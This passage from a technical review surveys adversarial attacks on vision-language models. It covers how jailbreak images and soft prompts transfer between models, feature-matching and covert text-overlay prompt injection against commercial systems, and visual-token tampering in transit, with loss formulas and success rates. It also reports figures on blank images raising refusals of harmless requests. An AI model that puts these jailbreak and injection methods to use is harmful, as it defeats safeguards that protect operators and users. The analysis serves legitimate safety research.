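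The attack failed completely on one related model, whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. The surrogate's projector and language model had been trained together from the start. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight close relatives of a target at once, the image scored near the maximum on the other targets but still failed on this one. So a difference in training that an outsider might never learn about can stop an image from transferring. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar" models.

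### Tests on classifiers and language models

After their proof about two idealised networks, Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on real ones to test their explanation for why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Their explanation is that attacks on the input transfer, but attacks on internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

The first experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seeds, and each was about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 images of one class and used one classifier, the surrogate, to train a single change that would make a classifier assign them all to another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the surrogate, or slightly less well. Changes to the values at a hidden layer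 worked on the surrogate but mostly failed on the others, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer. Training the change on up to seven classifiers together made no clear difference.

The pixel changes were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest budget, 0.25, is about four times the 16/255 common in attacks on vision-language models. A change that large could contain a rough picture of the target class, which any good classifier would recognise.

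Gupta and colleagues next tested eight language models in three groups. Models in the same group had vectors of the same width, so that a soft prompt trained on one would fit the others. The researchers trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to go in front of harmful requests, repeated the attack with five random seeds, and had GPT-4.1-mini score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Success on the surrogate model varied a lot with the seed. The soft prompts had almost no effect on the other models.

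This failure is less informative than it looks, because every language model has its own table of word vectors. Even an ordinary English question would probably lose its meaning if someone copied its vectors from a Llama model into a Qwen model. But this difference may not fully explain the failure, since the vectors that Trabucco and colleagues trained lost much of their effect even after conversion to the other model's word space.

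Gupta and colleagues attacked vision-language models with text alone. They trained GCG suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Some suffixes succeeded on up to 100% of requests to a new model, though the same suffix could fail completely on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. The choice of image encoder hardly mattered, which is unsurprising because the researchers supplied no images. The experiment shows that text jailbreaks transfer between the language models inside these systems, unlike Schaeffer and colleagues' images, but it doesn't explain why the images failed.

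### Soft prompts that do transfer

Gupta and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for internal attacks to transfer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts trained on one copy consistently worked on later copies from the same training run and on copies trained on different data, often as well as on the model they were trained on.

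They measured similarity in two ways, using 100 passages of web text. The first, the cosine similarity between two models' internal vectors for the same passage, was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned copies and below 0.05 for independently developed models. The second, CKA (centred kernel alignment), measures whether passages that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Unlike cosine similarity, CKA stays the same when one model's whole space is rotated. It was above 0.99 between fine-tuned copies and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models.

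A pair with high CKA and a cosine near zero looks like the rotated networks in the proof, which have the same internal structure but different directions. However, the paper's formula for CKA leaves out centring. Without centring, CKA can be close to 1 just because all of a model's vectors share one large component, as often happens in language models, so the cosine figures are better evidence here.

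Even those figures don't prove that alignment causes transfer, because the fine-tuned copies also have nearly the same weights. To separate the two explanations, one could rotate a copy's internal coordinates without changing what it computes, then test whether the soft prompt stops working and whether applying the same rotation to the prompt makes it work again.

### The attack trained after the projector

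The last result in Gupta and colleagues' paper is the closest to a visual-token attack. They trained a universal change to an image's vectors after the projector, using only the language model that follows, and then applied it to other vision-language models. They report that it transferred, but they don't give success rates or identify which of the models shared a language backbone.

The abstract attributes this transfer to models whose spaces are "sufficiently aligned" after the projector. That conflicts with another of the paper's findings. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers found that no pair of vision-language models had similar spaces after the projector. Only later, in the last layer of the language model, did the representations become highly similar, and the researchers report this for models with a common language backbone. (Their caption is more cautious about the projector,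 noting high CKA there for some groups of models.)

The conflict goes away if the similarity of the projectors' outputs is the wrong measure for predicting transfer. It compares how two models represent ordinary images, but the attack bypasses the projectors, so transfer depends on how the two language models respond to the same vectors. If both started from the same copy of Vicuna, they will probably respond similarly to a given set of tokens, even if their projectors turn the same photograph into very different tokens. On this reading, the result is another case of soft prompts transferring between fine-tuned copies of a model.

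If that reading is right, the attack should transfer well between models that share a language backbone but use different encoders, and hardly at all between models that share an encoder but use unrelated language models. Gupta and colleagues could have tested this by reporting results for each pair of models. If the attack also transferred between unrelated language models, the explanation here and much of theirs would be wrong.

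In either case, the experiment helps show what hinders the transfer of Schaeffer and colleagues' images. An attack that enters after the projector can transfer, while one that has to pass through another model's encoder and projector usually fails. Gupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion and attribute the failure to the projector.

### Changing what a closed model sees

Pixel attacks do reach closed models when the goal is different. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, and its title advertises a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack tries to make a model describe a picture chosen by the attacker. In its basic form, this kind of attack solves

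$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

where $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are public image encoders and $x_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target picture. Researchers call this feature matching. TokRA, in the previous section, matched the features of the very model it attacked. Here the attacker doesn't know the target's encoder and relies on its resemblance to public ones.

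The 90% success rate didn't hold for every model, even in 2025. In one comparison in the same paper, M-Attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0, but less than 20% on Claude 3.5. It also does much worse on newer models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran it on six commercial models with 1,000 pairs of images, and its success rate averaged 34.8%.

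Their own attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, with the same budget of 16/255. It matches the features of parts of the image as well as the whole, by sorting the patches of each picture into ten groups and pairing similar groups. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during training so that the attack relies less on the quirks of any one encoder. In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tried it on five newer models:

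| Model | Best earlier attack (%) | Jia and colleagues' attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The Claude models in these tests were easier to fool than the GPT models, the reverse of the 2025 result. A low attack success rate on one version of a closed model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on the next version.

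An attack counts as successful in these rates if GPT-4o scores the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked image and the target picture at 0.5 or higher out of 1, so the model's description only has to get the subject roughly right. The rates also depend on the images. The same attack averaged 85.5% across the six commercial models on a set of 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used for tuning and other tests, over ten points higher than on the full 1,000. The two older attacks they tested on both sets also did about ten points better on the smaller one, so those pairs were probably just easier.

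An attacker may want the model to produce a particular sentence rather than describe a general subject. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that matching a natural photograph gives little control over wording, since the same picture fits many captions. They instead used a picture of the desired words as the target and faintly overlaid those words on the source image. In tests on 1,000 images, GPT-4o produced something like the chosen sentence 64.7% of the time, GPT-5 54.4% and Gemini 2.5 73.2%. The attack succeeded on 7 of 100 images with Claude 4.5.

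A similarity of just over 0.3 counted as a success, and the average similarity on the three models was only 0.25 to 0.32, so the attack probably rarely controlled the exact wording. It was more precise when the goal was to make the model answer science questions with "None of the above". On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 82 of 100 questions, with an average similarity of 0.82.

Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. Without the target picture of the words, success on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22%. Without the text encoder's representation of the same words, success fell only to 70%. The attack seems to work mainly by making the model detect writing, which it then repeats or follows.

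### Jailbreak images that transfer

In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine three methods to make a model break its safety rules rather than misread a photograph: a text prompt that asks for two opposing answers, a trained suffix that fools content filters, and an adversarial image. They train the image so that its tokens after the projector resemble the word embeddings of a malicious system prompt, much as Geng and colleagues did with harmful requests.

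Yang and colleagues report that an image made for LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 44.3% of the time on nine models it had not been trained on, including commercial ones. It's doubtful that the image alone achieved this, because the table they cite for the figure only gives results for their full attack, which also has text components.

In a clearer test, an ablation, they trained one image using MiniGPT-4's encoder and gave it to six open models without the attack's other components. Excluding MiniGPT-4, the average success rate rose from 14.5% without an attack to 53.5% with the image. It rose from 25% to 85% on mPLUG-Owl2 but only from 10% to 17.5% on Llama 3.2. This is far more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues think the image transfers because many systems use similar encoders. They didn't test the image alone on commercial models, where the full attack succeeded about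 52% of the time on average.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, trained a single universal image on one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their attack, UltraBreak, changes two things about the usual search. It randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image at each step and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours large, simple shapes over fine noise. It also replaces the exact target sentence with a looser goal. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at position $t$ and $e_v$ is its embedding, the model's expected embedding is

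$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, e_v$$

and the loss is low when $\mu_t$ points in roughly the same direction as a weighted average of the target words from that position onwards. A reply that starts with a different but related word can therefore still lower the loss.

UltraBreak also puts each request inside a text wrapper that demands a list of steps and a fixed opening phrase. To see what the image adds, one has to compare it with the wrapper alone. These are the success rates on AdvBench, in per cent:

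| Model | Plain request | Wrapper alone | Wrapper and ordinary trained image | Wrapper and UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

The "ordinary" image uses the looser goal without the constraints on the pixels. It worked well on the surrogate but transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL and GLM, much like the 2024 images. Adding the constraints greatly improved transfer. On LLaVA-1.6, the wrapper alone jailbroke the model 91% of the time and the image added almost nothing, which is why results need to be compared with a wrapper-only baseline.

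On three small commercial models, UltraBreak raised the average success rate from 20.0% with plain requests to 32.3%. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so the attack succeeded on five to seven more per model. Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from this set. The rate rose on all three models, but this is weak evidence about closed models.

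*FORCE* (2025) similarly explains the earlier failures by arguing that ordinary jailbreak images rely on features peculiar to the surrogate and sit in sharp regions of the loss. If the loss near the best image rises as $\tfrac{1}{2}k d^2$ with distance $d$, and the best image for a second model lies a distance $d$ away, then ten times as large a $k$ (a sharper region) makes the increase in loss ten times as large. The FORCE attack therefore searches for flatter regions and weakens the spatial frequencies in the perturbation that carry little meaning.

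The newest results come from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. They trained two jailbreak images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and joined them with a curve:

$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2 x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,x_c + u^2 x_2, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

They then trained the control image $x_c$ so that images all along the curve would work. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images they sampled from the curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same endpoints. To find which of the many images on the curve transfer, the researchers trained two small classifiers for each target model, one to predict whether the model would answer and the other to predict whether the answer would be harmful.

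With Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, images from the transfer search succeeded on 70.0% of requests to InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% to Gemma-3-12B. FORCE, which doesn't use the transfer search's classifiers, reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same test. Plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between some unrelated open models in 2026. The goal was easier than that of Schaeffer and colleagues in 2024, because the transfer search trains for one request at a time and their images had to work for many.

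The attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models. FigStep, which uses plain pictures of the words, succeeded on 17.3% and 19.7%. But the classifiers are trained on the target's own replies, so the attacker has to query the target many times first. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which also includes requests for financial, legal and health advice. Cui and colleagues dropped such requests from another benchmark because a model may reasonably regard them as harmless. Financial advice had the second-highest success rate on both models, at 59.8% and 65.6%.

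### Why the attacker's goal matters

Changing what a model recognises in an image seems to transfer more easily than overriding a refusal. This makes sense because encoders are trained to represent the content of pictures. If a change moves a photograph of a dog towards "cat" in several public encoders, it has probably added something cat-like that another encoder will also detect. Developers want the target model to recognise cats well, and safety training doesn't teach it to resist doing so. The attacker also has a lot of room for error, since many different sets of tokens lead to an answer about a cat.

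A refusal depends more on the particular model. To override it, an ordinary jailbreak image has to produce tokens that make one language model comply despite its own safety training, and nothing in the training of other encoders makes them preserve that effect. Attacking more surrogates doesn't necessarily help the image carry over to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues could find one image that jailbroke eight models at once, perhaps because the image had enough room for a separate attack on each.

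The jailbreak images that transfer best partly support this explanation. Cui and colleagues found that UltraBreak's constraints caused text-like patterns to appear in the image, and suggest that models recognise these patterns because so many have learned to read text in pictures. If so, UltraBreak works partly by changing what the model recognises in the image.

Feature matching and image jailbreaks transfer very differently, even though both change pixels and both act on the language model through the projector. This is a problem for Gupta and colleagues' division between inputs and representations. They acknowledge that successful transfer attacks on images often have narrower goals than theirs, or use visible meaning such as writing, and that they don't know which difference is decisive. A fair test would keep the surrogates, pixel budget and target models the same and change only the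 goal. The studies here change several of these at once, and a score for a roughly correct caption isn't equivalent to a score for a useful harmful answer.

### What a related open model gives an attacker

A company might fine-tune an open vision-language model, keep the new weights private and sell access to it, while an attacker has the original model. If the service accepts only images, Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a jailbreak image trained on the original would sometimes work after light fine-tuning but rarely after extensive fine-tuning. The attacker could improve the odds by fine-tuning several copies of the original and training one image against all of them. This would resemble the successful attack on eight closely related models, but it could fail in the same way if the company had trained the projector differently.

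An attacker has a better chance if the service accepts visual tokens. The soft prompts that transferred between copies of Llama suggest that trained tokens would still work after light fine-tuning of the language model. They would also work with a new encoder or projector, as long as the language model stayed similar and accepted the same number of tokens. They would probably fail if the language model were replaced.

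An attacker who only wants a model to misdescribe a picture can build the attack without using that model. Jia and colleagues used five public surrogate models, none of which had to be related to the target, and reached success rates of 56–81% on the newest commercial models they tried.

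## Measurements of where visual tokens lie and why safety training misses them

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests before they attach a vision encoder to it. Every request in that training consists of word embeddings from a fixed table. Visual tokens can lie far from anything in the table, and the distance hypothesis is that refusals may therefore not carry over to requests made partly through an image. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) states a strong version of this, describing visual tokens as outliers to the language model and as the primary cause of its safety failures.

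Two other explanations could account for the same failures. Developers may have trained the model on too few harmful requests with images, which could cause failures wherever the visual tokens lie. Or continuous inputs may give an optimizer enough freedom to overcome ordinary safety training, even with vectors close to word embeddings.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is the distance between visual tokens and words, moving the tokens closer to words should restore refusals without further safety training. If the cause is a lack of safety training examples with images, training on harmful requests with images should help even if the tokens stay where they are. The optimizer's freedom can explain why trained images and tokens work, but not why ordinary pictures, which nobody has optimized, also weaken refusals.

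### Moving visual tokens towards words

Ding, Li and Zhang replaced each visual token $z_i$ with the word embedding that points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_{e \in V} \cos(z_i, e)$$

Here $V$ is the table of word embeddings. They measured the share of unsafe replies on two sets of harmful requests with images, SPA-VL Harm and a sample of 100 from VLSafe (in per cent):

| Model | SPA-VL, visual tokens | SPA-VL, nearest words | VLSafe, visual tokens | VLSafe, nearest words |
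|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0 | 39.3 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8 | 24.9 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8 | 35.1 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.6 | 21.5 | 15 | 7 |

The 7% reduction that the paper highlights is for LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. It is a drop of 7 percentage points, or about 15% of the original rate. In all four models, most of the unsafe replies on SPA-VL remained after the replacement.

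Ding, Li and Zhang report no image-understanding scores for the replacement, but their examples suggest that it loses much of the image's content. A picture of knives became a string of fragments that repeated "weapons" many times, and a picture of a man dressed as Batman hitting someone became repetitions of "Trump", "Bat", "art" and "handler". Their final defence hardly changes image-understanding scores, but it checks the image and the reply and leaves the visual tokens unchanged.

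The fall in unsafe replies is hard to interpret because the tokens moved closer to words and the model also lost most of the information in the picture. Either change could have made the model safer. Replacing the tokens with random words would help separate the two effects.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, used training to move the visual tokens, which keeps the picture usable. They first compared five models and found that those whose visual tokens differed more from text gave more unsafe replies, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.78 depending on the stage of training. With so few models, a correlation as strong as 0.78 would arise by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence.

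Their experiment is more informative. While training the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they added a penalty on the distance between the $m$ visual tokens $z_a$ and the $n$ embeddings $e_b$ of the accompanying text:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \|z_a - e_b\|^2$$

Across seven tests, the penalty lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%. The underlying language model, given text alone, had a rate of 12.4%, so the penalty closed about a seventh of the gap. It helped most with ordinary photographs related to the request (68.3% to 52.0%) and hardly at all with FigStep's pictures of written words (59.0% to 58.8%). Average performance on general image tasks fell only from 49.6 to 48.5. The unsafe rate fell more on two other models, by 8.9 points on ShareGPT4V and 24.3 points on MiniGPT-4.

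The penalty pulls each visual token towards the average text embedding, $\bar e$, rather than towards any particular word, because the token's average squared distance to the text embeddings equals $\|z_a - \bar e\|^2$ plus a constant. Before the change, distances between visual tokens and words were more than 30 times those between words, so the penalty may have worked largely by shortening the visual token vectors.

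One of the seven tests used adversarial images made with Qi and colleagues' method. The unsafe rate fell from 59.1% to 48.0% on LLaVA and from 59.5% to 14.8% on MiniGPT-4. These drops would be good evidence about trained inputs if each image had been optimized against the modified model, but an image optimized against the original model might just fail to transfer to the modified one.

### Pictures of text that lie closer to the text

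Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, found that harmful prompts rendered as images succeeded more often when the image was *closer* to the text prompt in embedding space. They rendered 1,000 prompts in twelve font sizes and with ten kinds of distortion, then measured the distance between each image and its prompt in two embedding models that map images and text into a common space. Across font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93 on four vision-language models.

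This doesn't directly contradict the distance hypothesis, because the distances came from separate embedding models and don't measure how far visual tokens lie from word embeddings inside the model under attack. They seem mostly to reflect how legible the text is. GPT-4o complied 0.3% of the time when the letters were 6 pixels high and 7.7% of the time when they were 20 pixels high.

The comparison with plain text is more of a problem for the hypothesis:

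| Model | Prompt as text (%) | Prompt as a 20-pixel image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

In these models, safety training doesn't seem to generally miss harmful requests in visual tokens, since the requests worked less well as images than as text. Misreading of the images may account for part of the difference.

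To test causation, Balakrishnan and Mendapara changed the pixels of 50 degraded images by up to 32/255 to bring them closer to their prompts in four embedding models. The success rate on heavily blurred images rose from 0% to 28% on Claude and from 52% to 72% on Mistral. But Mistral's rate fell on several other kinds of image, for example from 86% to 74% on those that combined blur, noise and low contrast.

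The gains came partly from making the text readable. On the 6-pixel images, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. Refusals fell in some other cases, such as from 27 to 19 for Claude on rotated text. The researchers had chosen images that failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, so the success rates on those two models started at zero and could not fall. Rerunning the unchanged images might also have produced a few successes.

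### What a blank image does

A blank image adds visual tokens without adding a harmful picture or any text. *VLM-Guard* (2025) reports that including a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 15% to 34% on 100 written requests. The paper also plots the model's internal state at the last token of each request, reduced to two dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests formed fairly distinct groups without an image but overlapped when an image was added. The overlap may be partly due to the reduction, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the full space.

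The effect varies a lot between models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to harmful requests and to harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The table gives rates without and with the image, in per cent. The harmful requests differed between the first four models and the last three, so only the changes are comparable:

| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests |
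|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 1 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 → 81 | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 → 7 | 38 → 37 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 → 2 | 48 → 55 |

The blank image made three of the commercial models more cautious and Pixtral much less cautious. Distance alone can't explain these opposite effects. Safety training is a more likely reason, since it could teach a model to treat an attached image as a warning sign. Zhang, Feng and colleagues didn't have the internal measurements to confirm this.

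Results within the Qwen family of models also suggest that training plays a role. The blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 and 1 percentage points in two older generations, and by 28 in the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B. The extra length of the input doesn't explain the increase. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the harmless requests with no padding and 86% with a large blank image, which adds 2,304 visual tokens. Adding about as many tokens of filler text left the rate at 54%.

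### Harmful requests inside the language model

Even if visual tokens start far from words, the language model might still bring the whole request to a state that triggers refusal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested this with 972 samples that exist both as text and as a combination of text and image. From the text versions, they computed a steering vector $\hat d$ that points from harmless requests towards refused ones, and measured how far along it a harmless request has to move before the model refuses. The table shows how many harmful requests the models refused and how many lay beyond that threshold, in per cent:

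| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Beyond threshold, text | Beyond threshold, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 89.0 | 51.9 |

Refusals also fell by 26 points on GPT-5.4-mini and 22 on Gemini-3-Flash. On average, 92% of the replies that weren't refusals at least partly addressed the harmful aim, so the models had mostly understood the requests.

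The refusal mechanism still worked with images. Pushing the internal states of harmless image requests along $\hat d$ made the models refuse 68–92% of them. An equal push in the opposite direction produced refusals at most 8% of the time, and one at right angles to $\hat d$ at most 18%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the boundary learned from text remains valid and that harmful requests with images fall on the wrong side of it. Their method supports a slightly weaker claim, because the direction came from text but they measured a separate threshold for requests with images. Forcing a refusal also doesn't show that the model would recognise harm by itself. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some directions predict a behaviour without affecting it.

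These measurements were taken at the last token, after the language model had processed both image and text, so they don't show where the visual tokens lie. They are consistent with the distance hypothesis, but also with a lack of training examples that include images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless text request and 1 is the average harmful one, safety training on image tasks moved Qwen3-VL's internal states for harmful requests from 0.23 to 0.56, and those for harmless requests only from 0.15 to 0.25. Training on examples with images can therefore move a language model's internal states for harmful requests closer to refusal.

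In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the visual tokens at each layer of Qwen2-VL with the word embeddings of unsafe concepts such as violence. The similarity was lower in attacks that succeeded than in attacks the model refused. The difference was very small in the early layers and grew with depth, which they interpret as a risk signal fading as it passes through the model.

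That pattern fits poorly with a simple distance hypothesis, because where the tokens lay when they entered the language model hardly distinguished the attacks that worked from those that failed. The growing gap is also hard to interpret. A language model processes tokens from left to right, so if the image precedes the request, the states of its visual tokens can't reflect the request or the decision to refuse. In that case, the gap could reflect differences between the images, some of which may show the danger more plainly.

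Wang and colleagues also intervened on the tokens. At the input layer, they found the few visual tokens most similar to unsafe words and added those word vectors $u_k$ to them:

$$h' = h + \sum_k s_k \frac{u_k}{\|u_k\|}$$

where $s_k$ is the token's cosine similarity to the word and the sum covers only words above a threshold. For pictures of text about illegal activity, attack success fell from 73.2% to 0% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 41.0% to 6.3% on DeepSeek-VL. Visual tokens can therefore trigger refusals if they contain a strong enough signal. The result doesn't establish that a missing signal caused the original failures, since adding the vector for "violence" might make a model refuse in any case.

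### Whether visual tokens read as words

Interpretability research reaches a different conclusion about how foreign visual tokens are. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for the words nearest to visual tokens in 15 vision-language models. They compared the tokens with the fixed word table, the model's output vocabulary, and the internal vectors that the language model computes for words in about three million captions. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the image.

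On average, 32% of visual tokens were readable from the word table, 24% from the output vocabulary, and 68% from words in context. The test was generous because a word could count if it described a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Results varied by model, with LLaVA-1.5-7B well over half and two larger models at about a third.

Even at the input, visual tokens most resembled the language model's representations of text in its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. The researchers had kept the language model frozen in nine of the models, so it hadn't adapted to images. Evidently a token can be far from every entry in the word table and still point in a direction that the language model uses for meaning, so distance from the table is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a token is. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a token with a familiar direction could still be unusually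 long.

Readable visual tokens don't guarantee a refusal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found words for the dangerous meaning inside the model even during successful visual attacks. It suggests that the model may check for safety before it has fully combined the meaning of the image and text. If visual tokens enter the model in a form that text takes only after several layers, they might also miss some early processing that refusal depends on. Krojer and colleagues didn't test this or any other effect on behaviour, and they leave soft prompts to future work.

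### From ordinary images to trained tokens

Most of these measurements use photographs, blank images or pictures of text. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (*Layer-wise Alignment*, 2025) came closer to a latent-space attack by changing the visual tokens without changing the image. They paired a harmless picture with a harmful request, but took the picture's features from an earlier encoder layer than the one used in training. The projector then turned these features into tokens of a kind the language model hadn't been trained on.

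Under an attack that needed no optimizer, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision still gave coherent answers, but more of them were harmful. The image and the request were the same, so the unfamiliar tokens must have caused the change. This is the clearest evidence here that tokens outside the training distribution can weaken refusals. Safety training on features from the affected layers then reduced attack success by up to 48%, so a lack of such training examples was also part of the problem.

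Attacks that train visual tokens may exploit the same weakness. An optimizer has less to do if ordinary visual tokens already make a model less likely to refuse, as on LLaVA-1.5, but may have more to do if the model becomes more cautious when it receives an image. None of these measurements shows how far trained tokens lie from words, or whether they need to be far away to work.

The text-only attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* barely moved the prompt's vectors, which suggests that attacks don't need tokens far from words. But the freedom to choose values between words matters a great deal, as shown by the attacks that failed after Chameleon's rounding. Bringing the tokens of ordinary images closer to words may therefore make those images safer without stopping an attacker who writes tokens directly.

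Researchers could test this by training visual tokens under a limit on their distance from the nearest word, then gradually loosening the limit. If the attack worked under a tight limit, the tokens would not need to be far from words. Trabucco and colleagues' vectors for harmless visual concepts worked under such a limit.

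## Tests of systems that store, send or accept visual tokens

The main objection to latent-space attacks is the one Zhang and colleagues made to soft prompts: an outsider can submit images but not embeddings.

It stops being true once anyone other than the operator can write to the language model's input, and some systems allow this.

### Models that users run themselves

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who targets someone else, so it doesn't answer them to point out that people who run an open-weight model can set its visual tokens to anything they like.

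These attacks have a victim other than the attacker only if users load tokens that someone else made. Loading them is technically easy. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, accepts precomputed image embeddings in place of a picture, and the LLaVA-1.5-7B example in its *Multimodal Inputs* reads them from a saved file. This route is hypothetical, but a user who loaded such a file from a stranger would be giving the model a soft prompt, with no picture to inspect first.

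### Changing tokens in transit

In split inference, one device encodes the image and sends the visual tokens to a server that runs the language model. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* considers an attacker who intercepts this traffic. The attacker has no access to the model at either end and must keep the number and width of the tokens unchanged. In the main experiment, the attacker alters 10% of the tokens.

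The researchers tested four simple changes on six models and four benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images. For the last column, the attacker picked the tokens to reverse by a search instead of at random:

| Model | No attack | Shuffled | Set to zero | Noise | Signs reversed | Signs reversed, chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 76.39 | 74.14 | 49.77 | 2.01 | 0.00 |
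| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 79.56 | 24.69 | 62.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 87.77 | 88.31 | 32.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 79.56 | 80.03 | 78.25 | 27.24 | 25.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 81.03 | 81.42 | 80.11 | 79.72 | 80.01 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 85.75 | 86.53 | 86.15 | 86.46 | 86.22 |

Reversing a tenth of the tokens destroyed the performance of all three Qwen models but barely affected InternVL3.5-38B. The researchers highlight a fall from 88.39% to 0.08% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which came from the search. Random choice alone lowered the score to 0.23%, so the search added almost nothing in that case.

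That score is lower than the 13.31% that Qwen2.5-VL-72B got on MMBench with every visual token set to zero, when it could presumably still answer some questions from the text alone. Guessing would get about half of HallusionBench's yes/no questions right, but reversing a tenth of the tokens brought all three Qwen models to 0.11% or less, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers. The attack on Qwen is therefore closer to disabling the model than to deceiving it, and a user would soon notice.

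The noise in the table is much larger than the researchers' description suggests. They scale it by each token's length and describe this as consistent with the token's original scale. But their formula multiplies that length by a random vector with $d$ entries of typical size 1, which is itself about $\sqrt{d}$ long. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where $d$ is 8,192, the noise would be about 90 times as long as the token, so a server could easily detect it by checking lengths.

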